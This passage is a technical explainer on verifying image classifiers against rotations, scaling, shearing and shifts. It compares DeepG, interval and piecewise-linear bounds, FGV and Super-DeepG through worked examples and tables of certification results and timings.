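| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, small contrast and brightness changes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling ±20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |

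Intervals certify some images when the transformation has one parameter, but none in the two rows with more than one. DeepG certifies a larger share in every row, although its rate also falls to 34.0% for the four-part combination. No random attack succeeded on that combination, so it is unknown whether the other 66% of the digits are robust. For CIFAR-10 rotations, certificates and successful attacks together account for nearly 99% of the images, so very few remain undecided.

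Three of DeepG's five authors had also worked on the interval method, so there seems less reason to worry that they may not have got the best out of it. The gap between the two methods depends on the network. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 2° either way, Balunović and colleagues certified 1.3% of images with intervals and 91.1% with DeepG on one large network. On another, trained with a provable defence, the rates were 77.8% and 82.2%, but this network classified only 40.2% of unaltered images correctly, against 83.8% for the first.

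DeepG differs from the interval method in that it uses sloping lines and bounds the whole pixel function at once. To separate the effects of these two differences, Balunović and colleagues also wrote linear rules for DeepPoly to handle the additions and multiplications in the transformation code. They call this version "Polyhedra", although it is a restricted form of the polyhedra method. The full method can take exponential time in the number of variables, and each pixel adds a variable.

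| Images certified | Intervals | Linear rules per operation | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift ±0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling ±4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing ±10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

For the quarter-pixel shift, linear rules for each operation raise the rate by 14 points, and bounding the whole function raises it by another 76. The second step also gives the larger gain for scaling and shearing. Most of DeepG's advantage therefore seems to come from avoiding the slack that builds up between operations, and much less from sloping lines alone.

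### When every pixel moves on its own

A box ignores how pixels depend on each other, so it should work well when they do not. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020) study a case like this in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*. They describe a deformation by a *vector field*, which gives every pixel its own small displacement. Rotations and shifts are vector fields whose displacements follow a pattern. In the most general version, each pixel can take its value from any source point within a distance $\delta$, independently of the other pixels.

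Here the tightest box is easy to compute. Within one interpolation region, a pixel's highest and lowest values always occur on the boundary of the area its source point can reach, so a program only has to check a few candidate points there. For greyscale images, the box is also exact, meaning that each image in it comes from some vector field. This holds because the source points move independently and each pixel can take every value between its extremes. For colour images, the box is generally not exact, because a pixel's three colour values share one displacement and so can't vary independently.

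Because the box is exact, any failure to certify a robust image must come from the verifier. Ruoss and colleagues certified 6% of 100 MNIST digits with DeepPoly, allowing displacements of up to 0.4 pixels horizontally and vertically. They certified 89% on the same network and box with a slower verifier that represents every ReLU exactly. The difference is entirely due to DeepPoly's approximations inside the network.

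Independent displacements can make an image look ragged, so Ruoss and colleagues also consider smooth vector fields, in which the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by at most $\gamma$. The box then contains images that no smooth field produces. In their worked example, each of two neighbouring pixels can move by up to 0.5. One has values $x_0$ from 0 to 0.25, the other has values $x_1$ from 0.25 to 0.75, and the proof succeeds if $x_1 - x_0$ is always more than 0.125. The box only shows that the difference is at least 0. Linear bounds in the horizontal displacements $v$ and $w$ of the two pixels give

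$$x_1 - x_0 \;\ge\; (0.5 + 0.5w) - (0.125 + 0.25v) = 0.375 + 0.5w - 0.25v$$

With $w = -0.5$ and $v = 0.5$, the right-hand side is again 0, so sloping bounds alone don't help, because the two pixels have separate displacements whose terms don't cancel. Adding the smoothness condition that $v$ and $w$ differ by at most 0.25 raises the minimum to 0.1875, and the proof succeeds. Rotation needs no such condition, because one angle fixes the displacement of every pixel.

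On the network where DeepPoly certified 6% of the digits, the smoothness condition raised the rate to 40% with $\gamma = 0.1$ and to 77% with $\gamma = 0.001$. The second setting allows little besides uniform shifts, since the displacements at opposite corners of a 28-by-28 image can differ by only about 0.05 pixels in each direction. Apart from border effects, a displacement limit of 0.4 pixels covers rotations of up to about 1.7°. At that angle, the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.03 pixels, so only the 40% result covers such rotations.

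### Counterexamples that no rotation produces

Singh and colleagues repeat the common claim that complete verifiers have no false positives. This is true for a noise ball, because the ball is exactly the set in question, but for rotation it is true only of the enclosure. In the two-pixel example, a complete verifier working on the box could return the image with A = 0.868 and B = 1 as a counterexample, even though no rotation produces it.

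Results from Batten and colleagues suggest that such spurious counterexamples occur in practice. They ran a complete verifier called Venus on 50 MNIST digits, once with linear bounds and once with tighter piecewise-linear bounds, which use several lines on each side. The results for a small two-layer network were:

| Transformation | Bounds | Certified | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 5° | Linear | 26% | 74% |
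| Rotation, 5° | Piecewise linear | 28% | 72% |
| Shearing, 0.2 | Linear | 20% | 80% |
| Shearing, 0.2 | Piecewise linear | 26% | 74% |

Venus reached a decision on every digit, since each row adds up to 100%. If both runs used the same 50 digits, at least three of them had a counterexample to shearing under the looser bounds and a proof under the tighter ones. The proofs mean the network classifies every sheared version of those digits correctly, so the counterexamples must have been spurious. The same reasoning applies to at least one digit under rotation.

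Many of the remaining counterexamples may also be spurious, since it would be surprising for an MNIST classifier to fail within 5° on 72% of digits. Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary network classified about 71% of digits correctly at every tested angle in a much wider range. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two networks are different and testing a grid of angles can miss failures.

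A counterexample found within the bounds may not be an image that rotation can produce, so each one still needs a check against the real transformation. On a six-layer network with rotations of 15°, tighter bounds raised the share of digits with a counterexample from 12% to 32%, because Venus settled more questions about the bounded set within its 30-minute limit. Batten and colleagues count this as an advantage of the tighter bounds, but the additional counterexamples aren't necessarily failures under rotation.

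Linear bounds make part of this check quick. The angle is one of the verifier's variables, so a counterexample can come with a specific angle. Rotating the original image by that angle and running the network once shows whether the network fails there. If it does, the failure is real. If it doesn't, the network might still fail at another angle, so the image remains undecided unless a tighter enclosure or smaller splits give a proof. A counterexample from a box doesn't include an angle, so the check must start by searching for one.

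## Turning sampled angles into bounds that hold for every angle

DeepG, by Balunović and colleagues, samples only a few angles, but a certificate has to cover all the others too. It fits a straight line under the sampled values of a pixel function, computes a limit on how far that line can rise above the function anywhere in the range, and lowers the line by this amount. The upper line is found the same way, but is fitted above the sampled values and then raised. DeepG computes each pixel's pair of lines independently, so the calculations can run in parallel.

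### Fitting a line to the samples

Given sampled angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, DeepG finds the slope $w$ and intercept $b$ that solve

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac1N \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(p(\theta_k) - (w\theta_k + b)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\theta_k + b \le p(\theta_k) \text{ for every } k$$

The quantity to minimise is the average gap between the samples and the line, and the constraints keep the line at or below every sample. Both are linear in $w$ and $b$, so this is a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly.

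The best line always touches at least one sample. Cohen and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If the line ran strictly below every sample, raising it by half the smallest gap would keep it below them all and reduce the average gap, so it couldn't have been the best.

With a single parameter, you can find the line by hand. A line's average height over the sampled angles equals its height at the average angle. So of the lines that stay below every sample, the best is the one that is highest at the average angle.

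Balunović and colleagues apply this to pixel (5, 1), whose values at five angles appeared earlier. They divide the range from 0 to π/2 radians into two splits and work on the one from 0 to π/4. The average of the five angles is 0.38. The line through the samples at 0.1 and 0.7 has slope

$$\frac{0.44 - 0.98}{0.7 - 0.1} = -0.90$$

and intercept $0.98 + 0.09 = 1.07$. It passes under the other three samples. Since 0.38 lies between 0.1 and 0.7, any line that is higher at 0.38 would have to rise above one of those two samples, so $1.07 - 0.90\,\theta$ is the best line.

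| Angle (radians) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | π/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | at most 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Fitted line, $1.07 - 0.90\,\theta$ | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Lowered line, $0.97 - 0.90\,\theta$ | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The fitted line is above the pixel's true value at both ends of the range. At 0 it reaches 1.07, which is brighter than white, so it is at least 0.07 too high. At π/4 it is about 0.06 too high. The five samples miss both errors because they all lie between 0.1 and 0.7. Sampling the two ends too would have removed both errors and left a smaller correction.

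### Bounding the worst violation

Let $f$ be the amount by which the line exceeds the pixel function:

$$f(\theta) = w\theta + b - p(\theta)$$

Where $f$ is positive, the line is too high and the bound fails. DeepG needs an upper limit on the largest value of $f$. Testing more angles can't provide one, but a Lipschitz constant $L$ for $f$ can. On an interval with midpoint $m$ and half-width $h$, no angle is more than $h$ from the midpoint, so

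$$f(\theta) \le f(m) + Lh$$

For pixel (5, 1), the earlier slope limit was 3.6 per radian. The fitted line adds its own slope of 0.9, so $L = 4.5$ is safe. Over the whole range from 0 to π/4, this gives a limit of about 1.6, which is useless because the fitted line never exceeds 1.07 and pixel values are never negative. Shorter intervals do much better. At 0.4 the line is 0.21 below the pixel's value, so between 0.35 and 0.45 the violation is at most

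$$-0.21 + 4.5 \times 0.05 = 0.015$$

DeepG uses this calculation in a *branch-and-bound* search, which repeatedly divides the range and discards the parts that can't contain the worst case. It keeps a list of intervals, each with an upper limit on $f$, and records $f_{\max}$, the largest violation found so far at any midpoint. At every step, it takes the interval with the highest limit, cuts it into smaller ones, evaluates $f$ at the new midpoints and computes new limits. It drops an interval once its limit is no higher than $f_{\max} + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance the user chooses.

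When no intervals remain, $f$ can't exceed $f_{\max} + \varepsilon$ at any angle, because every interval DeepG dropped had a limit no higher than $f_{\max} + \varepsilon$ at the time, and $f_{\max}$ never decreases. The search always finishes because $Lh$ shrinks as the intervals do.

In the example, DeepG can drop the interval around 0.4 as soon as it finds a violation near 0. It needs very short intervals only where the line comes close to its worst violation. With $L = 4.5$ and a tolerance of 0.02, an even grid would need 89 intervals. (Cohen and colleagues' version for graphics cards does use an even grid, because it is easier to run in parallel.)

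Balunović and colleagues speed up the search in two ways. DeepG computes a new slope limit for each interval, which is often much lower than the limit for the whole range. It can also use these limits to detect when $f$ only rises or only falls throughout an interval. The maximum is then at one end, so evaluating $f$ once there replaces all further cutting of that interval. Near 0 in the example, the pixel darkens slowly while the line falls by 0.9 per radian, so $f$ falls and is largest at 0.

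If the transformation has several parameters, the intervals become boxes and the limit adds up one term per parameter:

$$f(\kappa) \le f(m) + \sum_{i} L_i h_i$$

Here $\kappa$ is the list of parameters, $m$ is the centre of the box, and $L_i$ and $h_i$ are the slope limit and half-width for parameter $i$. DeepG then cuts the side with the largest product of length and slope limit, instead of the longest side, as is usual, because that side's parameter contributes most to the uncertainty.

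### Lowering the line

For the example, Balunović and colleagues report a violation of $v = 0.08$ with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, which means that the true maximum lies between 0.08 and 0.10. DeepG subtracts both numbers from the intercept:

$$1.07 - 0.08 - 0.02 = 0.97$$

The final lower line is $0.97 - 0.90\,\theta$. The proof that it is sound takes one line. From the definition of $f$, the fitted line equals $p(\theta) + f(\theta)$. Therefore

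$$w\theta + b - v - \varepsilon = p(\theta) + f(\theta) - (v + \varepsilon) \le p(\theta)$$

because $f(\theta) \le v + \varepsilon$ at every angle in the range.

The proof holds regardless of how DeepG found the line. Random sampling affects only how tight the bounds are, so the certificate is deterministic. Even a terrible initial line would become sound after a large enough shift. The fitting step is therefore not needed for soundness, but Cohen and colleagues found that it significantly improved precision in their experiments.

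An implementation should count the tolerance $\varepsilon$ only once when it shifts the line. In Balunović and colleagues' pseudocode, the search returns $f_{\max} + \varepsilon$, but their text then subtracts $\varepsilon$ again. A program that did both would lower the line by $\varepsilon$ more than necessary, making the bound looser but still sound. Batten and colleagues' pseudocode for a similar search returns the largest violation found without adding $\varepsilon$. A program that shifted its line by this number alone could produce an unsound bound, so it has to add $\varepsilon$ first.

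### Slope limits across several regions

The proof depends on the slope limit $L$, which must bound every slope of the pixel function in the interval, including the slopes on both sides of each bend. The slope formula from the earlier section applies within one interpolation region, but the source point may pass through several as the angle varies.

Batten and colleagues handle this by computing the range of the interpolated image's slopes in each relevant region, then taking the lowest and highest values over all the regions. They use the chain rule to combine these values with the speed of the source point and bound the pixel function's slope. DeepG bounds the slope using automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the code, one operation at a time. It uses an interval in place of each number, so the result is a range that contains every possible slope.

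This is the same interval arithmetic that gave such loose enclosures in the previous section, but the looseness does less harm here. If the slope limit is twice as high as it needs to be, the search takes longer because it has to cut the range into more pieces, but it still ends within $\varepsilon$ of the true maximum.

A limit that is too low is much worse. For example, as the image rotates from 0° to 11°, the source point for a pixel ten pixel widths to the right of the centre moves down by about 1.9 pixel widths. If the pixel's row and the row below are white and everything further down is black, the pixel stays white until the source point reaches the lower white row at 5.7°. It then darkens quickly, reaching a value of 0.09 at 11°.

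A faulty program might check only the region that contains the source point at the midpoint, 5.5°. All four corners of this region are white, so the slope there is 0. The program would then treat the pixel as white over the whole range, although it ends up nearly black. The enclosure would omit images that the rotation produces. The network could misclassify those images, and the verifier would still return "certified".

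Including a region that the source point never enters can only raise the limit, so a program should include any region it cannot rule out.

With one parameter, a limit on the slopes between bends is enough, but with two or more, a path can run entirely along a border between regions. This happens, for example, when a horizontal shift moves the source point exactly along a row of pixel centres. Batten and colleagues prove that the highest slope where the function is differentiable still gives a valid constant in this case.

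### How close the lines come to the best possible

Many different lines are sound, so Balunović and colleagues define the best one as the line with the smallest average gap over the whole split:

$$G(w, b) = \frac{1}{\theta_2 - \theta_1} \int_{\theta_1}^{\theta_2} \big(p(\theta) - (w\theta + b)\big)\, d\theta$$

Let $(w^*, b^*)$ be the sound line that minimises $G$. Their theorem states that for every $\delta > 0$ there is a number $N_\delta$ such that, with more than $N_\delta$ samples, DeepG's line satisfies

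$$|G(w, b) - G(w^*, b^*)| < \delta + \varepsilon$$

with high probability. With enough samples and a small enough tolerance, the average gap therefore comes as close to the minimum as the user likes. The phrase "with high probability" applies only to how tight the line is. The line is sound for any set of samples.

The theorem guarantees that $N_\delta$ exists but doesn't give its value, so a user can't use it to judge how good the line from 100 samples is. It also compares DeepG's line only with other single straight lines, and even the best of these can be far from the pixel function if that function bends sharply. $G$ measures each pixel separately, without regard to the network. A different line with a larger average gap might therefore lead to a proof if it were tighter at the angles where the network is closest to a mistake.

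Balunović and colleagues tested how quickly the bounds converge for rotations within ±2° combined with scaling within ±5%. The times are for computing the bounds.

| Samples | Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Average distance between the two lines | Certification rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
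| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

Reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 added nearly 42 points and took a tenth of a second longer. Going from there to 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 added only 1.7 points and took 38 times as long. The gap between the lines levels off at about 0.005. This remaining gap probably comes from the curvature of the pixel functions, so more sampling cannot remove it. These transformations are small, and wider ranges would probably leave a larger gap.

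Even 100 samples may be more than some problems need. Cohen and colleagues varied the number of samples for MNIST rotations of up to 30° in either direction. They saw no major improvement beyond ten samples with splits of 6°, and the number made no difference with splits of 0.5°.

### Several lines on each side

A single line can be a loose bound, as with the upper line for pixel (5, 1). Balunović and colleagues don't list this line, but the hand method gives $1.02 - 0.25\,\theta$ before any shift. It passes through the samples at 0.2 and 0.4, on either side of the average angle. At an angle of 0.7, the bound is 0.845, but the pixel's value is only 0.44.

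Batten and colleagues' piecewise-linear bounds (PWL) reduce this slack. They have the form

$$\max_{j=1,\dots,q} \{a_j\theta + b_j\} \;\le\; p(\theta) \;\le\; \min_{j=1,\dots,q} \{c_j\theta + d_j\}$$

where $q$ is the number of lines on each side. At each angle, the highest of the lower lines and the lowest of the upper lines are the ones that count.

The enclosure stays convex because a value lies below the minimum of several lines exactly when it lies below each of them. Each extra line therefore adds a linear inequality, and any set described by linear inequalities is convex. This works only if each line is valid over the whole range, not just where it is tightest.

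Optimizing a set of lines jointly is difficult because each line matters only where it is the tightest, which depends on the other lines. Batten and colleagues therefore first divide the range into subdomains, then fit one line per subdomain with a small linear program. Each program's objective includes only the samples in its subdomain, but its constraints cover every sample across the whole range. They prove that the result is never better than the joint optimum, and that some choice of subdomains would reach it. Finding that choice isn't feasible, so they choose the subdomains by a rule of thumb.

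With two lines per side, the rule first fits one ordinary line above the samples and one below. For the upper bound, it then cuts the range at the sample farthest above the lower line. For the lower bound, it cuts at the sample farthest below the upper line.

For pixel (5, 1), the sample at 0.4 is farthest above the lower line, with a gap of 0.21. The subdomain to its left contains the samples at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and its best line is again $1.02 - 0.25\,\theta$. The subdomain to its right contains the samples at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and its best line is $1.665 - 1.75\,\theta$, which passes through the last two samples.

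| Angle (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| One upper line | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.895 | 0.845 |
| Two upper lines | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The average gap at the samples falls from 0.105 to 0.003. The two lines cross at 0.43 radians, where the source point also enters a new region and the pixel function bends. The bound still needs a shift because the steeper line gives 0.29 at π/4, below the pixel's value of 0.30.

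Extra lines do not tighten the lower bound between the outermost samples, because the samples form an arch and the straight line between its ends is already the best convex fit from below. A lower bound that followed the arch would have to switch from a gentle line to a steeper one, and the region above it would no longer be convex. Batten and colleagues note that adding lines brings the bounds closer to the convex hull of the pixel's values, which is the smallest convex set that contains the curve. The bounds cannot be tighter than this hull, however many lines are used, so the superimposed image of two rotated 3s from the previous section stays inside the enclosure.

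The search for the worst violation works as before, except that it checks each line only on the stretch where that line is tightest. All the lines on one side then have to move by the same amount, the largest violation found on any stretch. If the program lowered each lower line by its own violation, a line that needed only a small shift could become the highest on a neighbouring stretch, where the search had not checked it.

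### Results with two lines per side

The extra lines help only if the network verifier can use them. DeepPoly allows only one line on each side, so Batten and colleagues use Venus, which turns the verification problem into a *mixed-integer linear program*. The lines become constraints in this program, and a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU represents whether it is active. The program describes the network exactly but can take very long to solve.

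Batten and colleagues' comparison of one and two lines per side, which produced the spurious counterexamples in the previous section, covered three networks from a 2020 verification competition and used no splits. Two of the networks have two and six fully connected layers with 256 ReLUs each. The third has two convolutional layers, and it showed the largest gains in certified digits:

| Transformation | Certified, one line | Certified, two lines | Average time, one line | Average time, two lines |
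|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% | 1,447 s | 1,044 s |
| Shearing, 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 1,548 s | 1,044 s |
| Scaling, 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 1,750 s | 1,663 s |
| Shift, 0.15 | 0% | 32% | 1,767 s | 1,397 s |

The abstract's claim that the method "resolves up to 32% more verification cases" matches the rows for shearing and shifts, where both differences are 32 percentage points, or 16 of the 50 digits. Batten and colleagues evidently counted only certified digits, because including counterexamples would give a larger number. On the six-layer network, for instance, the share of digits with a counterexample to scaling rose from 24% to 78%, though some of these counterexamples may not be real failures.

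Part of the gain on the convolutional network is in speed. With one line per side, Venus certified no digits under shifts and found a counterexample for only one, so it timed out on nearly all the rest. A longer time limit might have narrowed the difference.

The other two networks benefited much less. On the six-layer network, neither kind of bound certified more than 2% of the digits for any transformation. On the two-layer network, the extra lines raised the share of digits certified by at most six percentage points and made verification slower. For scaling, both versions certified 24% of the digits, but the average time rose from 1.1 to 51 seconds with the extra lines. Batten and colleagues explain that they tested this network only on very small transformations, for which the pixel functions are nearly straight. They also argue that tighter input bounds help more in deeper networks,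 because the benefit compounds from layer to layer.

They also measured the area between the bounds directly. For rotation, the relative advantage of two lines kept growing up to 15°. For scaling, it peaked at a magnification of 1.25 and then declined. Two lines work best when the pixel function has a single sharp bend, as in the example. When the function rises and falls many times, the two lines are nearly parallel and give bounds only slightly tighter than one line would.

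Batten and colleagues also compared their method with DeepG's published results, this time with the ranges split. DeepG's results come from DeepPoly, and those in the other two columns come from Venus.

| Certification rate | DeepG | One line, Venus | Two lines, Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° and shearing ±2% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% |

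For MNIST, the three rates correspond to 86, 89 and 91 of 98 digits. Three of the five additional digits came from using Venus with some extra pixel-value constraints that it can accept, and two came from the second line. For CIFAR-10, changing the verifier accounts for nearly 11 of the 12 points. Batten and colleagues acknowledge that much of this gain comes from the verifier, and attribute the small effect of the second line to the short ranges.

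They designed their method mainly for ranges that aren't split. Splitting requires a separate verifier run for every piece, while adding a line requires only a small linear program per pixel, and the verifier still runs once. Whether adding lines saves time depends on the verifier. Cohen and colleagues object that mixed-integer solvers struggle with large networks, and prefer many short splits with one line per side. On a short enough split, a pixel function is nearly straight, so a second line would tighten the bound very little.

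## Splitting the range of angles and the cost of certification

Shorter splits give tighter enclosures, but each split needs its own proof. If the network is right on everything in every split's enclosure, it is right at every angle between −30° and 30°, because each angle lies in at least one split. Splits may share endpoints or overlap, but a gap between two of them would leave some angles unproved. A program that rounds its endpoints must therefore ensure that each split begins no later than the previous one ends.

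One failed split leaves the image uncertified, though the proofs for the other splits still hold for their angles. If the network actually misclassifies the digit at 17.3°, the split containing that angle will fail however short it is. For a network that outputs a number, Yang and colleagues compute an output interval for each split and report the smallest interval that contains them all.

### Why shorter splits tighten the enclosure

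If a pixel function has Lipschitz constant $L$, its value changes by at most $Lw$ over a split of width $w$. The tightest box is therefore at most $Lw$ wide for that pixel, and this limit shrinks in proportion to $w$.

In the earlier example with two pixels, the network made a mistake when A + B exceeded 1.2, and a single box for 0° to 10° allowed a sum of 1.868. Splitting the range into five 2° intervals, each with its own box, tightens the bound enough to prove that the network makes no mistake between 0° and 10°. The box for 0° to 2° allows the largest sum of the five. In that box, A can reach $5\sin 2^\circ = 0.174$ and B can reach 1, so their sum is at most 1.174, which is below 1.2.

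Linear bounds improve faster. A smooth curve whose second derivative is at most $M$ in size stays within $Mw^2/8$ of the straight line between its endpoints, so halving the split cuts this limit to a quarter. At a bend, the gap shrinks only in proportion to $w$, but the number of bends doesn't grow as the splits get shorter. The curve for the pixel described earlier, 10.5 units to the right of the centre, can bend at eleven angles between −30° and 30°. If the range has 60 splits, at least 49 contain no bend.

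Short splits also remove most of the problem caused by convex enclosures, which contain averages of rotated images. Within a 1° split, the rotated images are nearly identical, so their average no longer looks like two superimposed digits.

### How the number of splits grows

When a transformation has several parameters, each split is a box with one side per parameter, and the number of splits is the product of the number of pieces along each side. The table shows the number of splits for MNIST, using the piece widths Yang and colleagues list for their verifier.

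| Transformation | Pieces per parameter | Splits | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±30° | 240 | 240 | 0.00045 s |
| Scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast, brightness | 20 × 80 × 2 × 1 | 3,200 | 0.0048 s |
| Shift ±2 pixels in both directions | 80 × 80 | 6,400 | 0.0090 s |
| Shearing ±2%, rotation ±2°, scaling ±2%, contrast, brightness | 16 × 64 × 16 × 1 × 1 | 16,384 | 0.024 s |

In the last row, rotation alone would need 64 splits, and adding shearing and scaling multiplies this by 256. The total is 68 times the number in the top row, although the range of angles is a fifteenth as wide. The time per split stays between 1.4 and 1.9 microseconds in all four rows, so the total time is roughly proportional to the number of splits.

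Refinement also takes more computation when transformations are combined. Halving the width of every piece doubles the number of pieces for rotation alone, but multiplies it by eight for rotation, scaling and shearing together.

### FGV: very many cheap splits

The times in the table come from the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), which Yang and colleagues designed to run on graphics cards. FGV uses intervals both for the pixels and inside the network. Interval bounds are loose, so FGV compensates by splitting the range of angles into very short pieces and keeping the computation for each one small.

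Most of the saving in computation comes from reusing the intervals for the interpolation weights. These weights depend on the transformation and the image size, but not on the pixel values, so FGV computes an interval for each weight once per split and uses it for every image in a batch, which can contain 10,000 images.

Yang and colleagues work through a three-by-three image scaled by up to 2% in either direction. The source point of the top left pixel can move by about 0.02 pixel widths horizontally and vertically. This gives the following weights:

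| Original pixel | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.55 | 0.96 to 1 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| Top centre | 0.50 | 0 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.01 |
| Middle left | 0.53 | 0 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.01 |
| Centre | 0.49 | 0 to 0.0004 | 0 to 0.0002 |

Adding the contributions gives a range of 0.53 to 0.57. The true value never exceeds 0.55, so the upper end is too high, but the error is small because the split covers a narrow range of angles.

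A graphics card works best when it performs the same calculation for every pixel, but each new pixel depends on different neighbours. FGV therefore computes a weight for every pair of new and original pixels. A 28-by-28 image has 614,656 such pairs. At a single angle, at most 3,136 of them, or 0.5%, have a weight above zero, and a short interval of angles adds only a few more. FGV stores only the nonzero weights, their positions and the number that belong to each new pixel. It then multiplies the weights by the image's pixel values and adds up the products for each new pixel.

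Yang and colleagues compared FGV with the algorithm that Semantify-NN uses to compute interval bounds under rotation. For a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 photographs, Semantify-NN took 22.81 seconds and FGV took 0.0026 seconds. FGV was still about 200 times faster without a graphics card and with one image at a time, so the hardware explains only part of the difference.

Passing the bounds for those 128 photographs through the network took 0.0043 seconds, so Yang and colleagues treat computing the pixel bounds as the bottleneck in earlier verifiers. But Balunović and colleagues measured the opposite on two large networks, where DeepG took 25 seconds to compute the pixel bounds and the network verifier took 528 and 1,652 seconds per image. The results differ because FGV uses plain intervals in the network step, while Balunović and colleagues ran the more precise DeepPoly on networks with more than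 300,000 neurons.

FGV's times per image are averages over the full test set of 10,000 images, so the time spent computing the weights is divided among all of them. A single image processed on its own would take longer than 0.00045 seconds.

### Super-DeepG: DeepG without the loops

Cohen and colleagues kept DeepG's linear bounds and redesigned the calculation for graphics cards. Their tool, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's two slow steps, which are the linear program that fits each line and the search for the worst violation.

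Since the best lower line always touches at least one sample, Super-DeepG tries each sample in turn as the point of contact. Once the line has to pass through the sample at $\theta_m$, only its slope is left to choose, and every other sample $\theta_k$ limits the slope through the quotient

$$\frac{p(\theta_k) - p(\theta_m)}{\theta_k - \theta_m}$$

For a sample to the right of $\theta_m$, the slope can't be higher than this quotient, or the line would rise above that sample. For a sample to the left, it can't be lower. The best line is the one that is highest at the average angle. Super-DeepG therefore takes the highest allowed slope if the point of contact is to the left of the average, and the lowest if it is to the right. (Cohen and colleagues' printed formula has these two cases the other way round. This looks like a misprint, since the outermost samples would then have no slope to choose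 from.)

For example, pixel (5, 1) has five samples. The slope of a line through the sample at 0.1 radians has upper limits of −0.10, −0.20, −0.48 and −0.90, so the best slope is −0.90. A line through the sample at 0.2 would need a slope of at least −0.10 and at most −1.06, which is impossible. Lines through the samples at 0.4 and 0.5 are impossible for the same reason. The sample at 0.7 gives a slope of −0.90 again and therefore the same line as before, $1.07 - 0.90\,\theta$. A graphics card can do these few subtractions and divisions for all pixels at once.

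To make the line sound, Super-DeepG cuts the split into $N$ equal intervals and checks the line at all their midpoints in one pass. It lowers the line by the worst violation it finds, plus an allowance of $L|\Delta\theta|/(2N)$ for the angles between midpoints, where $|\Delta\theta|$ is the width of the split. To keep this allowance within the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the number of intervals must satisfy

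$$N \ge \frac{L\,|\Delta\theta|}{2\varepsilon}$$

For MNIST, Cohen and colleagues use $L = 29$ per radian, close to the 27 derived earlier for the pixel function alone. With a 1° split, which is 0.01745 radians, and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this gives

$$N \ge \frac{29 \times 0.01745}{0.002} = 253.1$$

so 254 intervals are enough. Cohen and colleagues list 247, which is what the formula gives if 1° is rounded to 0.017 radians. With 247 intervals, the allowance is 0.00102 instead of 0.001. The bound is still sound as long as the program subtracts the allowance for the $N$ it actually used.

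For a fixed tolerance, shorter splits barely change the total size of this mesh. Sixty splits of 1° need 15,240 intervals in all, compared with 15,190 for ten splits of 6°. Short splits take more computation because they require fitting more lines and running the network verifier more often.

Additional parameters require much more computation. With three parameters, each split needs $N^3$ cells, or about 16 million if $N$ is 254. The fitted plane then touches four samples, compared with two for a line, and Super-DeepG has to try every group of four. There are 210 such groups for ten samples and about 41 billion for 1,000. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this a bottleneck because ten samples were enough in their tests, but those tests covered only transformations with one or two parameters.

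### Measured speed

Cohen and colleagues ran Super-DeepG on an Nvidia V100 graphics card, with a network verifier that uses linear bounds. DeepG can't use a graphics card, so they ran it on a 20-core processor. They gave both tools the first 100 test images and the same networks and splits.

| Transformation | Splits | DeepG certified | DeepG time | Super-DeepG certified | Super-DeepG time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
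| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98% | 210.72 s | 98% | 0.40 s |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 86% | 48.38 s | 86% | 1.14 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 65% | 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 1% | 69% | 248.13 s | 75% | 0.83 s |
| MNIST, shift ±1 pixel in both directions | 0.2 pixels | 98% | 460.93 s | 98% | 1.34 s |

The percentages are certified accuracy, and the times are averages per image. Super-DeepG was 527 times faster for MNIST rotations with 1° splits and 315 times faster for CIFAR-10 rotations. Super-DeepG took longer with 6° splits than with 1° splits because it used 1,000 samples per split and a much finer mesh for the 6° run. With ten samples, the 6° run took 0.13 seconds and the CIFAR-10 rotations took 1.90 seconds, and neither lost any certificates.

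The speedups depend partly on how DeepG was run. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a slower processor and their software container made their DeepG times longer than the published ones. Yang and colleagues also timed DeepG and report 19.12 seconds for MNIST and 78.18 seconds for CIFAR-10, with the same 86% and 65% certified. The two groups' MNIST times differ by a factor of 2.5, which different hardware could explain, but their CIFAR-10 times differ by a factor of 31, so the settings probably differed too. Super-DeepG's 7.58 seconds is still about ten times faster than the 78.18 seconds Yang and colleagues report.

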